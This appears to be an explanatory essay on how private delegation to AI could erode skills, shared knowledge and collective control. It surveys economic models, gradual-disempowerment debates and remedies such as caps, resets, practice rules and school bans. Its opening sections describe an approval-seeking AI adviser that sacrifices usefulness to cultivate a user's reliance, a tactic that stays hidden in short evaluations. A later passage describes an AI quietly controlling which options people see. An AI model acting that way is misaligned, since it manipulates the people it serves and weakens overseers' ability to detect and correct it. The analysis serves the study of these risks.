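The reward is Ruth's approval, which depends on how useful she finds each message and on how much she already relies on the adviser. Someone who has stopped second-guessing advice tends to rate it more highly. In each round, the adviser can give its most useful answer, which doesn't increase her reliance, or a slightly less useful one that does.

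In Oberman's main example, a cultivating message lowers approval by 0.1 in the current round. It also raises reliance from zero to 0.01, and because reliance doesn't fade, this adds 0.01 to approval in every later round. The adviser values each round at 95% of the one before.

In a 15-round conversation, a cultivating message sent in the first round can raise approval in the 14 rounds that follow. That extra approval is worth 0.097, slightly less than the adviser loses by sending the message, so the adviser sticks to useful answers. With 16 rounds and the same reward, the extra approval is worth 0.102, which exceeds the loss, so the adviser cultivates. An evaluator who tested the adviser only in conversations of 15 rounds or fewer would see no cultivation.

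When the relationship has no end, the result depends on how much weight the adviser gives later rounds. The table applies Oberman's formulas to the same example.

| Value of each round relative to the one before | Rounds of cultivation | Reliance in the end |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0 | 0% |
| 95% | 64 | 47% |
| 99% | 229 | 90% |

The adviser cultivates Ruth's reliance at the start and then stops, because each message adds less as her reliance grows. Oberman compares this with a company that charges low prices to win customers and profits from them later. After the adviser stops, Ruth remains just as reliant if nothing makes her reliance fade.

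The exact threshold is sensitive to the model's assumptions. If reliance faded by 5% a round, the first cultivating message would add only about 0.097 to approval even in an endless relationship. That is less than the approval it loses up front, so the adviser would never cultivate. The threshold also disappears if cultivating loses no approval up front. Users may immediately prefer a flattering answer to a useful one, and an adviser rewarded for approval would then flatter them in a conversation of any length.

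Oberman calls the equation a caricature, and it omits several things that matter for Ruth. In the equation, the quality of the advice doesn't affect her reliance, although she started trusting her assistant because it was usually right. She either follows the advice or does what she would have done anyway, so she can't learn from it and make a better plan of her own. She has only one adviser, and her wants never change. Her reliance is also a single number, whereas a real person might trust an assistant with directions but not with her pension.

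Ruth's unaided skill doesn't decay either. If the adviser disappeared after a thousand rounds, she would choose as well as she did at the start. Oberman recognises this and notes that loss of skill would be a further harm, even if the adviser had no incentive to cultivate reliance. Skill does fade in the models of Caosun and Aral and of Huang and Vishnoi, but no supplier in those models tries to increase delegation. Reliance would probably be harder to reverse in a model that combined skill loss with a supplier that encourages delegation, because Ruth would have a growing practical reason to follow the advice.

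### What different ways of charging reward

The adviser in Oberman's model seeks approval, while real suppliers seek revenue, which is related but can have a different time horizon. A company that trains its assistant on users' ratings of single answers rewards only immediate approval. But if it then releases whichever version brings more users back the following month, it may unintentionally select for reliance.

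With a flat subscription, extra delegation costs the supplier money. *Routing, Cascades, and User Choice for LLMs* (2026) notes that providers pay for computing every time someone uses a model, and that dissatisfied users may cancel. Suppose Ruth pays $20 a month and each task costs the supplier 5 cents. The supplier keeps $15 in a month when she delegates 100 tasks and $5 when she delegates 300. Heavier use is still worth encouraging if it makes her stay much longer, since forty months at $5 leave the supplier $200, while ten months at $15 leave it $150. The most profitable subscriber would be one who feels unable to cancel but seldom uses the service. A flat subscription therefore gives the supplier more reason to make Ruth need the assistant than to make her use it often. Higher-priced plans for heavier users reduce this difference.

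A supplier that charges for each use earns more when customers delegate more, provided the fee exceeds the cost of computing. But paying for each task also gives customers a reason to consider whether it is worth delegating. *How should AI be priced?*, from the Toulouse School of Economics, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google charge developers per token without volume discounts, and interprets this as a sign that they are putting adoption and growth ahead of short-term profit. This fits the investment stage of Klemperer's theory, although strong competition could also keep prices low.

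When advertising or sales commissions fund the assistant, Ruth pays nothing for an extra task, so she has no reason to hold back, and the company earns more from each one. Advertising revenue depends mainly on how long she spends with the assistant, which could even favour a slow, chatty one that leaves the decisions to her. Commission revenue depends on purchases, so the company would earn most if Ruth let the agent buy things and stopped comparing offers herself. Of these arrangements, a commission comes closest to the incentive in Oberman's model.

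Suppliers have room to charge more. Brynjolfsson and colleagues put the value of AI tools to American users at $172 billion a year, about twelve times the estimated $14.2 billion that consumers worldwide paid for them in 2025. A company planning to profit from dependence later might well start with prices this low, but so might an ordinary competitive industry. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that innovators kept only about 3% of the total gains from major technological advances in the second half of the twentieth century.

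Evidence of harvesting would be stronger if a company raised prices for established users while still offering newcomers a cheap start, and stronger still if those users stayed despite having good alternatives. So far, prices have mostly fallen. The Toulouse School of Economics reports that the cost of AI as capable as GPT-4 fell by about 90% in its first 16 months on the market, and OpenAI now offers its Dots agents on a cheaper plan.

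## Can many private choices to delegate add up to a loss of collective control?

Suppose a million people each lose some skill by delegating to AI, and each person's loss affects nobody else. The total may be large, but it is only the sum of their private losses. The country is better off if they all judged correctly that the time they saved was worth more than the skill. If present bias made them misjudge this, they are worse off, but nobody has lost any say over the economy or the state. Ruth's habit can contribute to a loss of collective control only if it has an externality, as it did when her neighbour lost the bank counter.

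### What one person's judgement is worth to others

Suppose Ruth spends time and effort worth 10 units a year on keeping up her own judgement. She gains 4 units from this, because she sometimes catches a mistake by her assistant. Everyone else gains 10 units in total, for instance because her complaints make an insurer change a bad rule. The combined gain of 14 is more than the 10 she puts in, but Ruth herself would lose 6, so she stops.

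If everyone in her town is in the same position, they all stop and get nothing. If they had all continued, each would have given up 10, gained 4 from their own judgement and 10 from other people's, and ended up 4 better off. Even if Ruth foresees all of this and is perfectly patient, she still does best by stopping.

Before AI, using her own judgement might have been worth 12 to her, because she had no other way to choose an insurance policy. She put in the 10 it took for her own sake, and her neighbours benefited as a by-product. A good assistant cuts the value to her from 12 to 4 without replacing what her neighbours received.

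These numbers are invented, and delegation could also help other people. If millions of assistants compare prices every two months, insurers may have to charge less even to customers who have no assistant. Anyone arguing that delegation causes collective harm therefore has to identify a benefit that people neglect when they delegate. Two economic models from 2026 include such a benefit, one from shared knowledge and the other from the data that AI learns from.

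### Shared knowledge

Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, assume that a good decision takes both general knowledge, such as how a disease works, and specific knowledge, such as one patient's symptoms. A person who makes an effort to learn acquires some of each. The specific knowledge benefits her. The general knowledge adds a little to what the whole community knows, but she ignores this benefit to others. For example, a programmer who tracks down a rare bug mainly wants her own system to work again. Publishing a clear explanation would help many others but benefit her very little.

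In this model, AI advises people about their own situations. Better advice gives them less reason to make an effort to learn, so they add less to general knowledge, which also goes out of date. With less general knowledge, people can do less with what they learn about their own situations, so they make even less effort.

Whether general knowledge declines or collapses depends on the elasticity of effort, which is the percentage by which effort falls when its reward falls by 1%. The critical value in the model is 4. Once general knowledge is scarce, halving it reduces the effort needed to maintain it to a quarter. At an elasticity of 4, the effort people actually make also falls to a quarter. At an elasticity of 6, it falls to an eighth, which is too little to maintain what remains, so knowledge keeps shrinking.

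If the elasticity is below 4, general knowledge settles at a positive level no matter how accurate the AI is, but a more accurate AI lowers that level. If the elasticity is above 4, the outcome depends on the AI's accuracy and on how much the community knows at the start. The table shows results from Acemoglu and colleagues' equations using invented values, with an elasticity of 5. A decision succeeds only if the person gets both the general and the specific part right.

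| Chance of getting the specific part right | Long-run chance of getting the general part right | Long-run chance of a good decision | Knowledge collapses if the general chance starts below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 68% (no AI) | 95% | 65% | 1% |
| 75% | 93% | 69% | 3% |
| 80% | 85% | 68% | 13% |
| 82% | 73% | 60% | 26% |
| 85% | 0% | 0% | any level |

This community makes its best decisions when the AI raises the specific chance to about 77%. At 82%, its decisions are already worse than with no AI, and above 83% its general knowledge disappears whatever the starting point. Yet no one could do better by being the only person to ignore the AI, because one person's effort makes no noticeable difference to what the community knows.

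Acemoglu and colleagues prove that, under a mild condition, a similar pattern holds for the model in general. Long-run welfare rises with the AI's accuracy up to some point, which may be zero, and falls beyond it. Better ways of pooling what people learn always raise welfare and make collapse less likely.

An elasticity above 4 is high compared with estimates of how working hours respond to pay, which are usually below 1. People may find it easier to skip learning than to skip work, though. Acemoglu and colleagues note that compulsory training, as in medicine, makes effort less responsive. A complete collapse also requires that specific knowledge is useless on its own and that AI adds no general knowledge. When their model lets AI produce general knowledge too, some general knowledge survives even if people stop making an effort, so this mechanism should weaken as AI does more research.

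There is some evidence that people do contribute less. Acemoglu and colleagues cite research that found less activity on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions, as people turned to AI, and a decline in the reading and writing of Wikipedia articles on subjects that ChatGPT covers well. Cai puts the fall in weekly contributions to Stack Overflow at 25%. But a fall in contributions needn't mean an equal fall in new knowledge, since many of the missing questions may have been easy ones.

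### The data AI learns from

In Cai's model, workers try to respond correctly to changing conditions, such as the state of a market, and an AI learns from records of what they did. A worker who uses her own judgement adds new information to the records, while one who follows the AI mostly repeats what they already contain. With Cai's calibrated values, a beginner who delegates everything adds about a thousandth as much information as a beginner who works unaided, and an unaided expert adds about four times as much as an unaided beginner.

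Each worker ignores this effect because her own records are a tiny part of the data. She delegates too much because her use of AI does less harm to her than to everyone together. She also loses skill in Cai's model, which assumes that workers who delegate everything learn only a quarter as fast.

The result is a skill trap. Cai measures skill on a scale where beginners start at 13.5 and experts reach 29.6. If newcomers arrive with a range of skills, those above about 25.5 become experts, while those below drift towards 16.4 and delegate everything. Without AI, all of them would move towards 29.6. If all newcomers arrive as beginners, workers delegate 88% of their work, average skill falls from 25.4 to 16.8, and data quality falls by about half.

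Cai estimates how much of this loss comes from the neglected effect by comparing these workers with workers whose AI use is set by a planner who takes the data into account. With beginners entering, average skill under the planner is 21.7, so the neglected effect accounts for 4.9 of the 8.6 points lost. The planner accepts the rest of the loss because the least skilled workers would learn too slowly to recover within their careers. A good part of the trap would therefore exist even if nobody's delegation affected anyone else.

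AI may need little fresh human data, which would make the externality small. Cai accepts this for tasks with clear success and frequent feedback, such as formal mathematics, but argues that most professional work is different. Cai also finds that making AI process data 20 times as efficiently doesn't solve the problem, because workers then delegate 99% of their work and generate even less new information. But AI systems have so far kept improving as more people delegated to them, so any damage to the data hasn't been large enough to stop progress.

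In both models, people are harmed because decisions or AI systems get worse. The gradual disempowerment argument is about AI that works so well that institutions no longer need people. If AI learned to produce all its own knowledge and data, both externalities would shrink, but so would people's bargaining power. The models therefore give more support to the claim that private delegation could make a society poorer than to the claim that delegation could make a society powerless.

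### Who can decide an outcome

Moon and Boudreaux (2026) measure control directly in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, a report for the research organisation RAND. They use social choice theory, the mathematics of group decisions. A decisive coalition is a group that can settle an outcome when its members agree, and it is minimal if losing any one member would end that power. In a committee of five that decides by majority, any three members form a minimal decisive coalition, so there are ten such coalitions.

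Suppose such a committee decides which flood claims Ruth's company will pay. Moon and Boudreaux describe three ways for people to lose their part in the decision:

- *Disenfranchisement* means that fewer people decide. If the company automates part of the work and abolishes two of the seats, any two of the remaining three members can settle the matter.
- *AI enfranchisement* means that AI systems join the group. If they take two of the five seats, only one of the ten coalitions is entirely human, so people can overrule the AIs only when all three of them agree. With a third seat, the AIs can decide without them.
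- *Agenda control* means that an AI decides what people get to choose from. All five members may be human, but they vote on three options that an AI picked out of forty.

In RAND's interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux calls agenda control the most subtle of these routes because people never find out which options the AI left out. Counting votes wouldn't reveal it. It is also the closest to Ruth's habit, because her agent already chooses which offers she sees.

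People seem open to similar help with public decisions. In a survey by the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), 47.8% chose AI assistance for deciding how to spend local taxes and 28.0% chose human assistance. CIP distinguishes AI that helps people decide from "democratic surrender", in which AI replaces them. Agenda control could blur that distinction, because an AI that draws up the shortlist may have made most of the decision.

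In the model's formal end state, a single minimal coalition decides everything. This doesn't necessarily mean that AI has taken over, since the coalition could be a human dictator or all twelve members of a jury that must be unanimous. Moon and Boudreaux therefore also track who belongs to the coalitions, along with their size and distribution. These measures could help detect a loss of control, but explaining why people would let it happen requires a model of behaviour.

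### From lost skill to lost oversight

*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) argues that delegation wears away human capacity, that people without this capacity can't contest decisions, and that the loss then becomes irreversible. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue that each step in such a chain needs its own evidence, and that delegation alone doesn't establish permanent disempowerment. People may still have the right to decide, other systems to turn to, and institutions that can change the arrangement.

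No study seems to have tested whether experienced people become worse at catching an AI's errors after months of delegating, so the evidence for the first step is thin. Even if they do, society may still be able to oversee the AI. Airline passengers can't fly a plane and most patients can't read a scan, yet countries regulate aviation and medicine fairly well. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues more generally that people might keep control of the things they care about without directly controlling AI systems.

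Relying on pilots and doctors is only a partial precedent for delegating to AI, however. When Ruth leaves her insurance to a human broker, the skill stays with somebody who votes, needs a wage and could testify against the insurer. If she and all the brokers leave it to AI, perhaps no human has the skill. Passengers benefit from examiners who can fly and from a pilot who doesn't want to die in a crash. A second doctor's opinion is useful because doctors make different mistakes, but it would be much less useful if the patient, both doctors and the regulator all consulted the same AI model.

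Still, a small number of skilled people could do a lot. Suppose an AI wrongly refuses 2% of claims. An assessor who checks 150 claims at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one of these errors, whether the company handles 10,000 claims or 10 million. Suppose also that 10 of the 1,000 people in Ruth's town could provide the whole public benefit of good judgement. The town could pay each of them the 6 they would otherwise lose, at a cost of 0.06 per resident.

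One person losing a skill is therefore very different from everyone losing it, but a skilled minority is enough only under certain conditions. The assessor must be able to choose for herself which claims to check and recognise an error from the file, which is difficult if an AI wrote it. She also needs a successor, who must have somewhere to learn the job once AI has taken over the routine claims. And people who can't judge a claim themselves must be willing to believe her even when their own AI assistants report that nothing is wrong.

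### From lost oversight to lost influence

People who can't check an AI's decisions may still get what they want if it serves them faithfully. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of disempowerment in everyday AI use, notes that deferring to AI isn't inherently a problem. Davidson (2025) argues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that if AI is aligned, meaning that it pursues the aims of the people it serves, not handing it control could be a grave mistake, because people are often selfish and incompetent.

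Davidson finds the gradual disempowerment argument convincing mainly when it relies on misaligned AI or when power ends up with a few people. He points out that even if wages disappeared, people would still own companies and other assets, so the income would go to them. They could also tax whatever AI systems earned. He guesses that all of humanity losing power despite aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

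In a reply to Davidson's essay, Kulveit argues that people can receive an income without having control. The British customs service still collects money in the king's name, but the king no longer has much say in how the government spends it. Income from assets also depends on the state continuing to protect property. Another reply points out that a worker who loses her savings can earn more, but a pensioner who loses her pension may starve. Kulveit also expects a government's AI systems to serve the institution rather than any of the people in it, so officials might end up approving whatever the systems propose.

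A further objection to the royal example is that kings mostly gave up power after violence or under threat of it, and that Charles I and Louis XVI were beheaded. Such losses of power resemble the sudden takeovers in older writing on AI more than a slow loss that nobody notices.

Davidson's view is less reassuring than it may seem. Humanity as a whole would not be disempowered if a few thousand owners and officials kept their power while everyone else, including Ruth, lost any say over the economy and the state.

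Faithful AI agents might prevent this loss of control by giving ordinary people more power. Ruth's assistant could read every line of a contract or appeal against a refused claim, which she would never have time to do herself. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* describes a possible system in which each citizen has an AI that learns her political preferences and represents her in a legislature where millions of such agents debate and vote. People who have little political voice today could benefit most.

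Kulveit (2025), in *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerment*, agrees that such agents would help a little, but expects companies and governments to have stronger ones. If Ruth sues a large company today, its lawyers may be better than hers, but they are still human. In future, her cheap AI model might face the most powerful one the company can afford. The company's agents could also share information and work towards one goal, while the agents of its million customers would each have a different goal.

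People's agents might coordinate much better than people do now, at least if they shared some values, according to a reply to Kulveit's essay. The outcome depends partly on how much a stronger model gains when it negotiates with a weaker one. Kulveit's research group tried to measure this by having AI systems bargain with one another, but had to cut the work to almost nothing for lack of funding.

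### From lost influence to permanence

Boudreaux gives three reasons why people might not regain control. AI systems would have to agree to give it back, people might no longer have the necessary skills, and removing AI from all the institutions that use it would be costly. The first reason assumes that AI is already in charge and may refuse, so it can't explain how AI got there. The other two could apply before AI is in charge.

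In the models, a community can often recover lost knowledge. Suppose the community in the table has an AI that gives people an 85% chance of getting the specific part right, so that general knowledge is shrinking towards zero. If the community removes the AI, knowledge recovers unless the chance of getting the general part right has already fallen below 1%. Limiting the AI to 80% is enough only if the community acts before that chance falls below 13%, and after that it needs a more drastic remedy. At an elasticity below 4, any remaining knowledge is enough for recovery.

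Cai's results suggest that cost is the greater obstacle. If all workers start as beginners, a planner's correction raises lifetime welfare by 11.8% in the long run, but the gain is only 0.3% after subtracting the output lost while people rebuild their skills. A small extra cost of removing AI would cancel that gain, and a society might then accept the loss even though it could reverse it.

People might also resist long before then. *Why do we need social singularity?* argues that gradual scenarios include only feedback that makes the problem worse, and so describe a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. History gives us good reason to expect conflict over a change this large. Davidson adds that people have time to understand a slow problem and respond to it, and that everyone would want to solve it if everyone were losing power.

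Ruth's town shows that wanting a solution isn't always enough. Everyone there would gain if they all kept up their judgement, but each person does better by leaving it to the others. They need a binding agreement and enough influence over their institutions to get one. Resistance is therefore most useful early on, while people still have that influence. In another reply to Davidson, one of Kulveit's co-authors adds that some powerful people might knowingly accept a century of wealth and let their AI do as it pleases afterwards. Others would then have to make similar deals to keep up.

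### Habit or competition

Competition may matter more than any of this, and it can make firms adopt AI even if they have no habit of delegating to it. Suppose human review adds 3% to an insurer's costs and its profit margin is 2%. If its rivals drop human review and cut their prices, the insurer must do the same or lose money.

*Who's in Charge?* suggests that people will first compete with mixed teams of humans and AI systems, and only later with AI systems working alone. If these teams win because they are faster, but their work reflects human values less well, important work could gradually move away from what people want.

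Davidson doubts that competition would go so far. Only a few countries and companies lead in AI, they deal with one another repeatedly, and truthful AI advisers could warn them where they were heading. But rivals who would all gain from an agreement may still fail to agree on how to share the gains. Davidson also makes the best case he can against his own view. In it, hundreds of powerful people would have to cooperate, and no country could verify another's AI without seeing secrets that the other refuses to reveal. He finds this case coherent but not very likely.

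Consumer habit could still make competition more damaging by removing the demand for alternatives to AI. As long as many customers want a person to assess their claims, an insurer can offer this at a higher price. Suppose a department of human assessors costs $1 million a year. That is $10 each for 100,000 customers, but $100 each if 90,000 of them come to prefer AI. Each customer who leaves makes the service more expensive for those who remain, until the insurer closes it. This is probably the most direct way for Ruth's choices to limit everyone else's, but none of the models described here combines a consumer habit with this kind of externality.

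## Which interventions do these models say would work?

The right remedy depends on what has gone wrong. If Ruth foresees the downsides of delegating, makes the choice herself and harms nobody else, the models give no reason to intervene, even if she eventually loses all her skill. Warning her wouldn't change much, because Caosun and Aral assume she already knows about the loss and find that she may accept it anyway.

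Information does help someone who has the facts wrong. In the earlier example, Ruth's total value fell to 9.97 because she overestimated how much the AI helped. If she timed her work with and without AI and discovered the mistake, she would hand over 5% of her work instead of 12.5%, and her total value would rise to 10.03, slightly more than the 10 she would get without AI.

### Taxing or offsetting harm to others

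When delegation harms other people, the standard remedy in economics is a tax equal to the harm. In the stable example of Becker and Murphy's model of habit-forming goods, a lasting price rise eventually reduces a habitual user's consumption by about twice as much as a brief one. The full effect takes many years, so a government that judged the tax after one year would see only about 60% of the reduction. If the government then repealed the tax, use would recover unless it had already fallen below an unstable steady state.

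The social media experiment suggests that announcing the tax early would do little to make people cut down before it starts, although in theory it should. Participants barely reacted to payments they knew were coming. The tax would also have to apply to each task, because the price of a flat subscription has little effect on how much Ruth delegates.

Nobody appears to have tried taxing delegation. A tax on every delegated task would discourage harmless delegation as well as harmful delegation. In Ruth's town of 1,000 people, a tax high enough to keep everyone practising their judgement would have them spend 10,000 units of effort a year. Paying ten skilled people to provide the same public benefit would require only 100 units. Another alternative is to improve how people pool knowledge, which always raises welfare in the model of Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar.

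### Limits for people who break their own plans

A charge can also help someone whose delegation harms only herself, if she delegates more than she planned to. Suppose Ruth, who produces 1 unit a year unaided, has the present bias described earlier. Her long-run plan is to delegate 12.5% of her work, but because of the bias she delegates 27.5%. A charge of 0.30 for each full unit of work she delegates would bring her back to 12.5%.

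The same charge would affect other people differently. The table compares Ruth with two people who have no present bias: a colleague, and a specialist whose AI is twice as useful (an α of 2). It assumes that everyone gets back what they paid in charges.

| Total value to | No policy | Charge of 0.30 | 12.5% cap for everyone | Limit she sets herself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 9.93 | 10.16 | 10.16 | 10.16 |
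| Colleague | 10.16 | 10.00 | 10.16 | 10.16 |
| Specialist | 13.91 | 13.68 | 11.41 | 13.91 |

The specialist loses 2.5 under the universal cap, more than ten times what Ruth gains. Limits that people set for themselves avoid this loss, but they work only if Ruth knows about her bias. If she doesn't, she sets no limit and stays at 9.93.

People want such limits for social media. Allcott and colleagues report that 89% of those offered a tool for limiting their screen time used it, and that participants were willing to pay to keep it afterwards. Self-control problems added less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than an hour for 32%, so Allcott and colleagues suggest default limits that users can change or turn off. A default would reach people who are unaware of their bias, and the specialist could opt out. However, Ruth could also opt out in the moment of weakness that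 the limit is for. Making any change take effect a day later would help prevent this.

Time limits make little sense for an AI agent, since Ruth can delegate a week of errands in one sentence. She would need to limit the kinds of task she delegates, for instance by telling the assistant never to write her first draft.

If a researcher's problem is temptation, a limit on AI use has to put the AI out of her reach. But removing it from everyone would hurt the least patient researcher in Fudenberg and Levine's model, lowering her value from 0.82 to 0.75. An AI-free room that people could choose to work in would suit both her and her more patient colleagues.

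### Paying managers for skill as well as output

When a manager decides how much AI Ruth uses, limiting Ruth's behaviour doesn't address the cause. Caosun and Aral suggest evaluating managers over a longer period. In the neutral case, a manager who looked five years ahead instead of three would have Ruth hand over 20% of her work instead of 26%, and her total value would rise from 9.97 to 10.10. A firm could do this by delaying part of a manager's bonus, or by reclaiming it if the team's skill later declined.

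The firm could also pay for skill directly. For the three-year manager to make Ruth's choice, the bonus scheme would have to count each unit of the team's unaided skill as an extra 58% of a unit of output. That requires measuring skill, which few firms do. Measuring output instead wouldn't work, because AI raises output at first whether or not output later falls. Caosun and Aral recommend regular tests without AI and asking staff to explain their reasoning. They also propose an experiment, apparently not yet run, in which a firm randomly gives some managers short-term bonuses and others bonuses based on several years.

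Their case for training is less straightforward. Their main equation uses a single rate for both learning and forgetting. Doubling that rate reduces Ruth's long-run loss of output from 1.6% to 0.5%, but mainly because she now loses skill so quickly that she delegates less, and her total value falls from 10.16 to 10.05. Real training should speed up only the learning. If the equation had separate rates and Ruth kept delegating an eighth of her work, doubling the learning rate alone would leave her with 93% of her skill instead of 87.5%.

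Caosun and Aral also want firms to redesign work so that the result depends more on the worker's judgement. For example, junior lawyers could write their own analysis before seeing the AI's, or a diagnostic AI could present several possible diagnoses with its reasoning. In the model, this lowers α and raises β. If α falls from 1 to 0.8 and β rises from 1 to 1.3, Ruth delegates slightly more than before, about 14%, and keeps slightly less skill. But the equation assumes that she learns nothing by reviewing the AI's work, so it leaves out the main benefit of such a design. The experiments with students and programmers are a better argument for redesign, because those who questioned the AI learned more than those who accepted its answers.

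### Keeping people able to take over

Firms have their own reason to preserve workers' skills, because someone must do the work when the AI fails. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) models a firm that chooses how closely to involve a worker who is less capable than its AI. Involving her lowers output now but builds her skill for later. The model separates the AI's capability (how well it performs when it works) from its reliability (how often it works).

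Reliable AI makes skill harder to maintain, because the worker gets less practice at taking over. At the learning and erosion rates used in two of the illustrations, the firm must keep the worker 57% involved to preserve her skill if the AI fails 45% of the time, 86% involved if it fails 10% of the time, and 98% involved if it fails 1% of the time.

Meanwhile, the firm has less reason to keep workers involved as it expects fewer AI failures. With the numbers from the main example, a firm that expects its AI to fail 35% of the time in the next period keeps its least skilled workers fully involved. If it expected failures only 25% of the time, it would involve nobody. Those failure rates are far too high for a useful commercial product, but the direction of the effect is plausible, and firms will probably stop investing in human backup while they still need it.

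In this version, the firm gives the least skilled workers the most attention because they have the most to learn and it can pay them less. But when workers can move to a rival and employers pay similar wages for similar skill, employers compete partly by offering jobs that build skill. They then favour workers who are already close to the AI's level, because additional skill raises those workers' future wages most and the firm loses little output by involving them.

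Caosun and Aral expect workers who can easily leave to push employers towards uses of AI that preserve skill. Singh and colleagues find that this depends on how much workers care about the skill a job builds. If they care only a little, firms invest less in training when workers can easily leave, because they may lose the people they train to a competitor. In one example with two identical firms, one trains its workers and earns 7.47 per worker, while the other trains nobody, benefits from the first firm's training and earns 7.73.

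A law that made it easier to change jobs could therefore help experienced staff but leave beginners with less training. Beginners are also most at risk in Huang and Vishnoi's model. An industry-wide training requirement could prevent firms from free-riding on training by others. Some employers already have their own rules. Singh and colleagues cite the oil company Shell, which requires early-career staff to frame a problem themselves before using AI.

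### Restraining a supplier that gains from reliance

Suppose instead that the AI adviser encourages Ruth to depend on it, as in Oberman's model. Oberman examines two safeguards: a cap on how much of her behaviour can follow the advice and a periodic reset of the adviser's memory.

In his simplest example, a 30% cap on reliance guarantees that Ruth can still secure 70% of what she could achieve alone, whatever the adviser tells her. The general guarantee is much weaker. If each round matters 95% as much as the one before, it provides no useful protection unless the cap is below 5%. The adviser can also still build reliance up to the cap. Somebody outside the relationship must impose the cap, and Oberman notes that the people running institutions that could do so use AI themselves.

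A reset changes the adviser's incentives. An adviser with the patience assumed earlier has no reason to cultivate reliance in sessions of 15 rounds or fewer. The limit has to be shorter for a more patient adviser, but in this example 11 rounds is short enough for any adviser, because the extra approval can't make up for the initial loss from cultivating reliance.

This result assumes that Ruth's reliance returns to zero at each reset. Deleting the assistant's memory of Ruth doesn't delete her trust in the assistant, and if her trust survives, building it can still benefit the assistant in later sessions. Neither safeguard stops her unaided skill from fading or reverses earlier harm. If the adviser has already steered her pension into a poor fund, the money stays lost. Both safeguards also have drawbacks for Ruth, since a cap blocks good advice along with bad, and an assistant whose memory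 of her is regularly deleted can't keep track of her bills.

Making it easier to change provider is a gentler remedy than these, but it conflicts with them. In the earlier example, a free month paid off only if the provider had more than a one-in-three chance of keeping Ruth. If portable data cut that chance to one in four, the provider would no longer offer the free month. But competition brings cheaper and better assistants, which encourage delegation. Easier switching would also let Ruth export her history before a reset and upload it afterwards, and let a pupil whose tutor gives only hints move to a chatbot that gives answers.

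Portability is therefore a good remedy for high prices and for suppliers that profit from dependence, but a poor one for dependence on AI in general.

### Slowing the growth of reliance

Huang and Vishnoi show that having people adjust their reliance on AI more slowly in response to results helps those who are less skilled than the AI, because they have more time to learn before they delegate most of their work. It harms people who are more skilled than the AI, because they take longer to reduce their reliance.

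Another variant has a learner who reacts twice as strongly to evidence against the AI. More starting points then lead to full skill, but the equations imply that this helps only people who are already better than the AI, because a beginner sees no evidence against it until she overtakes it. A useful rule would make delegating a task slower than taking it back. For instance, an assistant could take on a new kind of task only once a month but let the user take one back at any time.

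Adding friction to delegation has a larger effect. Suppose an AI has a skill of 0.9, but friction makes the learner treat it like one with a skill of 0.5. A learner whose own skill is 0.5 can then start with a reliance of up to 33% and still reach full skill, compared with 1% without the friction. The friction could be as simple as having to attempt a problem before asking for help. The model doesn't include the burden this places on someone who delegates for good reasons.

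Penalties for AI-written work are less promising. Huang and Vishnoi assume that teachers grade AI work more harshly when they detect it, with a penalty that depends on the AI's errors. Even if a teacher detected every case, an AI with a skill of 0.9 would still be as attractive as one with a skill of 0.68. A perfect AI would incur no penalty, so schools would lose this deterrent as AI improved.

### Requiring practice

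Park and colleagues propose that people do 20% of their tasks without AI, and report that this "preserves 92% more" capability. In their simulation, average skill ends at 0.31 with the rule and 0.16 without it, so people who started at 0.8 still lose most of their skill even with the rule. The paper's other prominent figure, a 2.7-fold improvement, comes from random AI outages a quarter of the time, not from the 20% rule. Under other settings, they find that outages improve skill by a factor of 1.2 to 11.

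A 20% rule works no better in the other models. The table shows how much skill remains in the long run. Park and colleagues' figures are for an AI at 90% of expert ability. The other two columns are for people who delegate everything the rule allows, and the decay strength in Huang and Vishnoi's equation is set to 2.

| Work done without AI | Park and colleagues | Caosun and Aral | Huang and Vishnoi |
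|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22% | 10% | 5% |
| 20% | 31% | 20% | 11% |
| 40% | 53% | 40% | 25% |

Nobody has tested these predictions. They may be too pessimistic for experts, because relearning is usually faster than learning, and a little practice may be enough to maintain an existing skill. The US aviation regulator recommends that airline pilots fly manually more often, but far less than 40% of the time.

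If AI makes staff 25% more productive, working without it one day a week reduces the week's output by about 4%. The loss is larger if their skills fade despite this practice, because they then get less done on the day without AI. Practice is most valuable for skills that people will need, such as checking the AI.

Planned practice has clear advantages over unreliable AI. Random failures force people to practise, but they also delay work and leave unexpected mistakes. A partly reliable AI can also lower output because people stop preparing for its failures, as an earlier example showed. A firm can get the same practice by choosing which tasks people do themselves. It needs to check that they do those tasks, since Ruth's colleague would leave the hard claims until the AI came back.

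### What the school bans can be expected to do

The largest current attempt to restrict delegation is in American schools. In September 2026, New York City stopped younger pupils from using generative AI at school. The rule affects nearly 600,000 pupils, about two thirds of the city's total (Klein, 2026, *New York, Los Angeles Restrict Student AI Use. Will Other Districts Follow?*). Los Angeles is restricting access for all its pupils during the 2026–27 school year while it writes new guidelines (Sunil, 2026, *Los Angeles school district restricts generative AI access for all students*).

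Both districts have restricted AI before. Los Angeles banned ChatGPT in December 2022, and New York blocked it in January 2023. Mills Rodrigo (2026), in *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums*, recounts that New York's schools chancellor was ready to embrace ChatGPT by May 2023, and that Los Angeles was considering a more permissive policy by August.

If pupils have a stable habit, a temporary ban will have little lasting effect on it. In the weekly example with Ruth, she would delegate 5 decisions in her first week back after a long break, half her usual 10. Ten weeks later she would be delegating more than 8 a week, and the number would still be rising toward 10.

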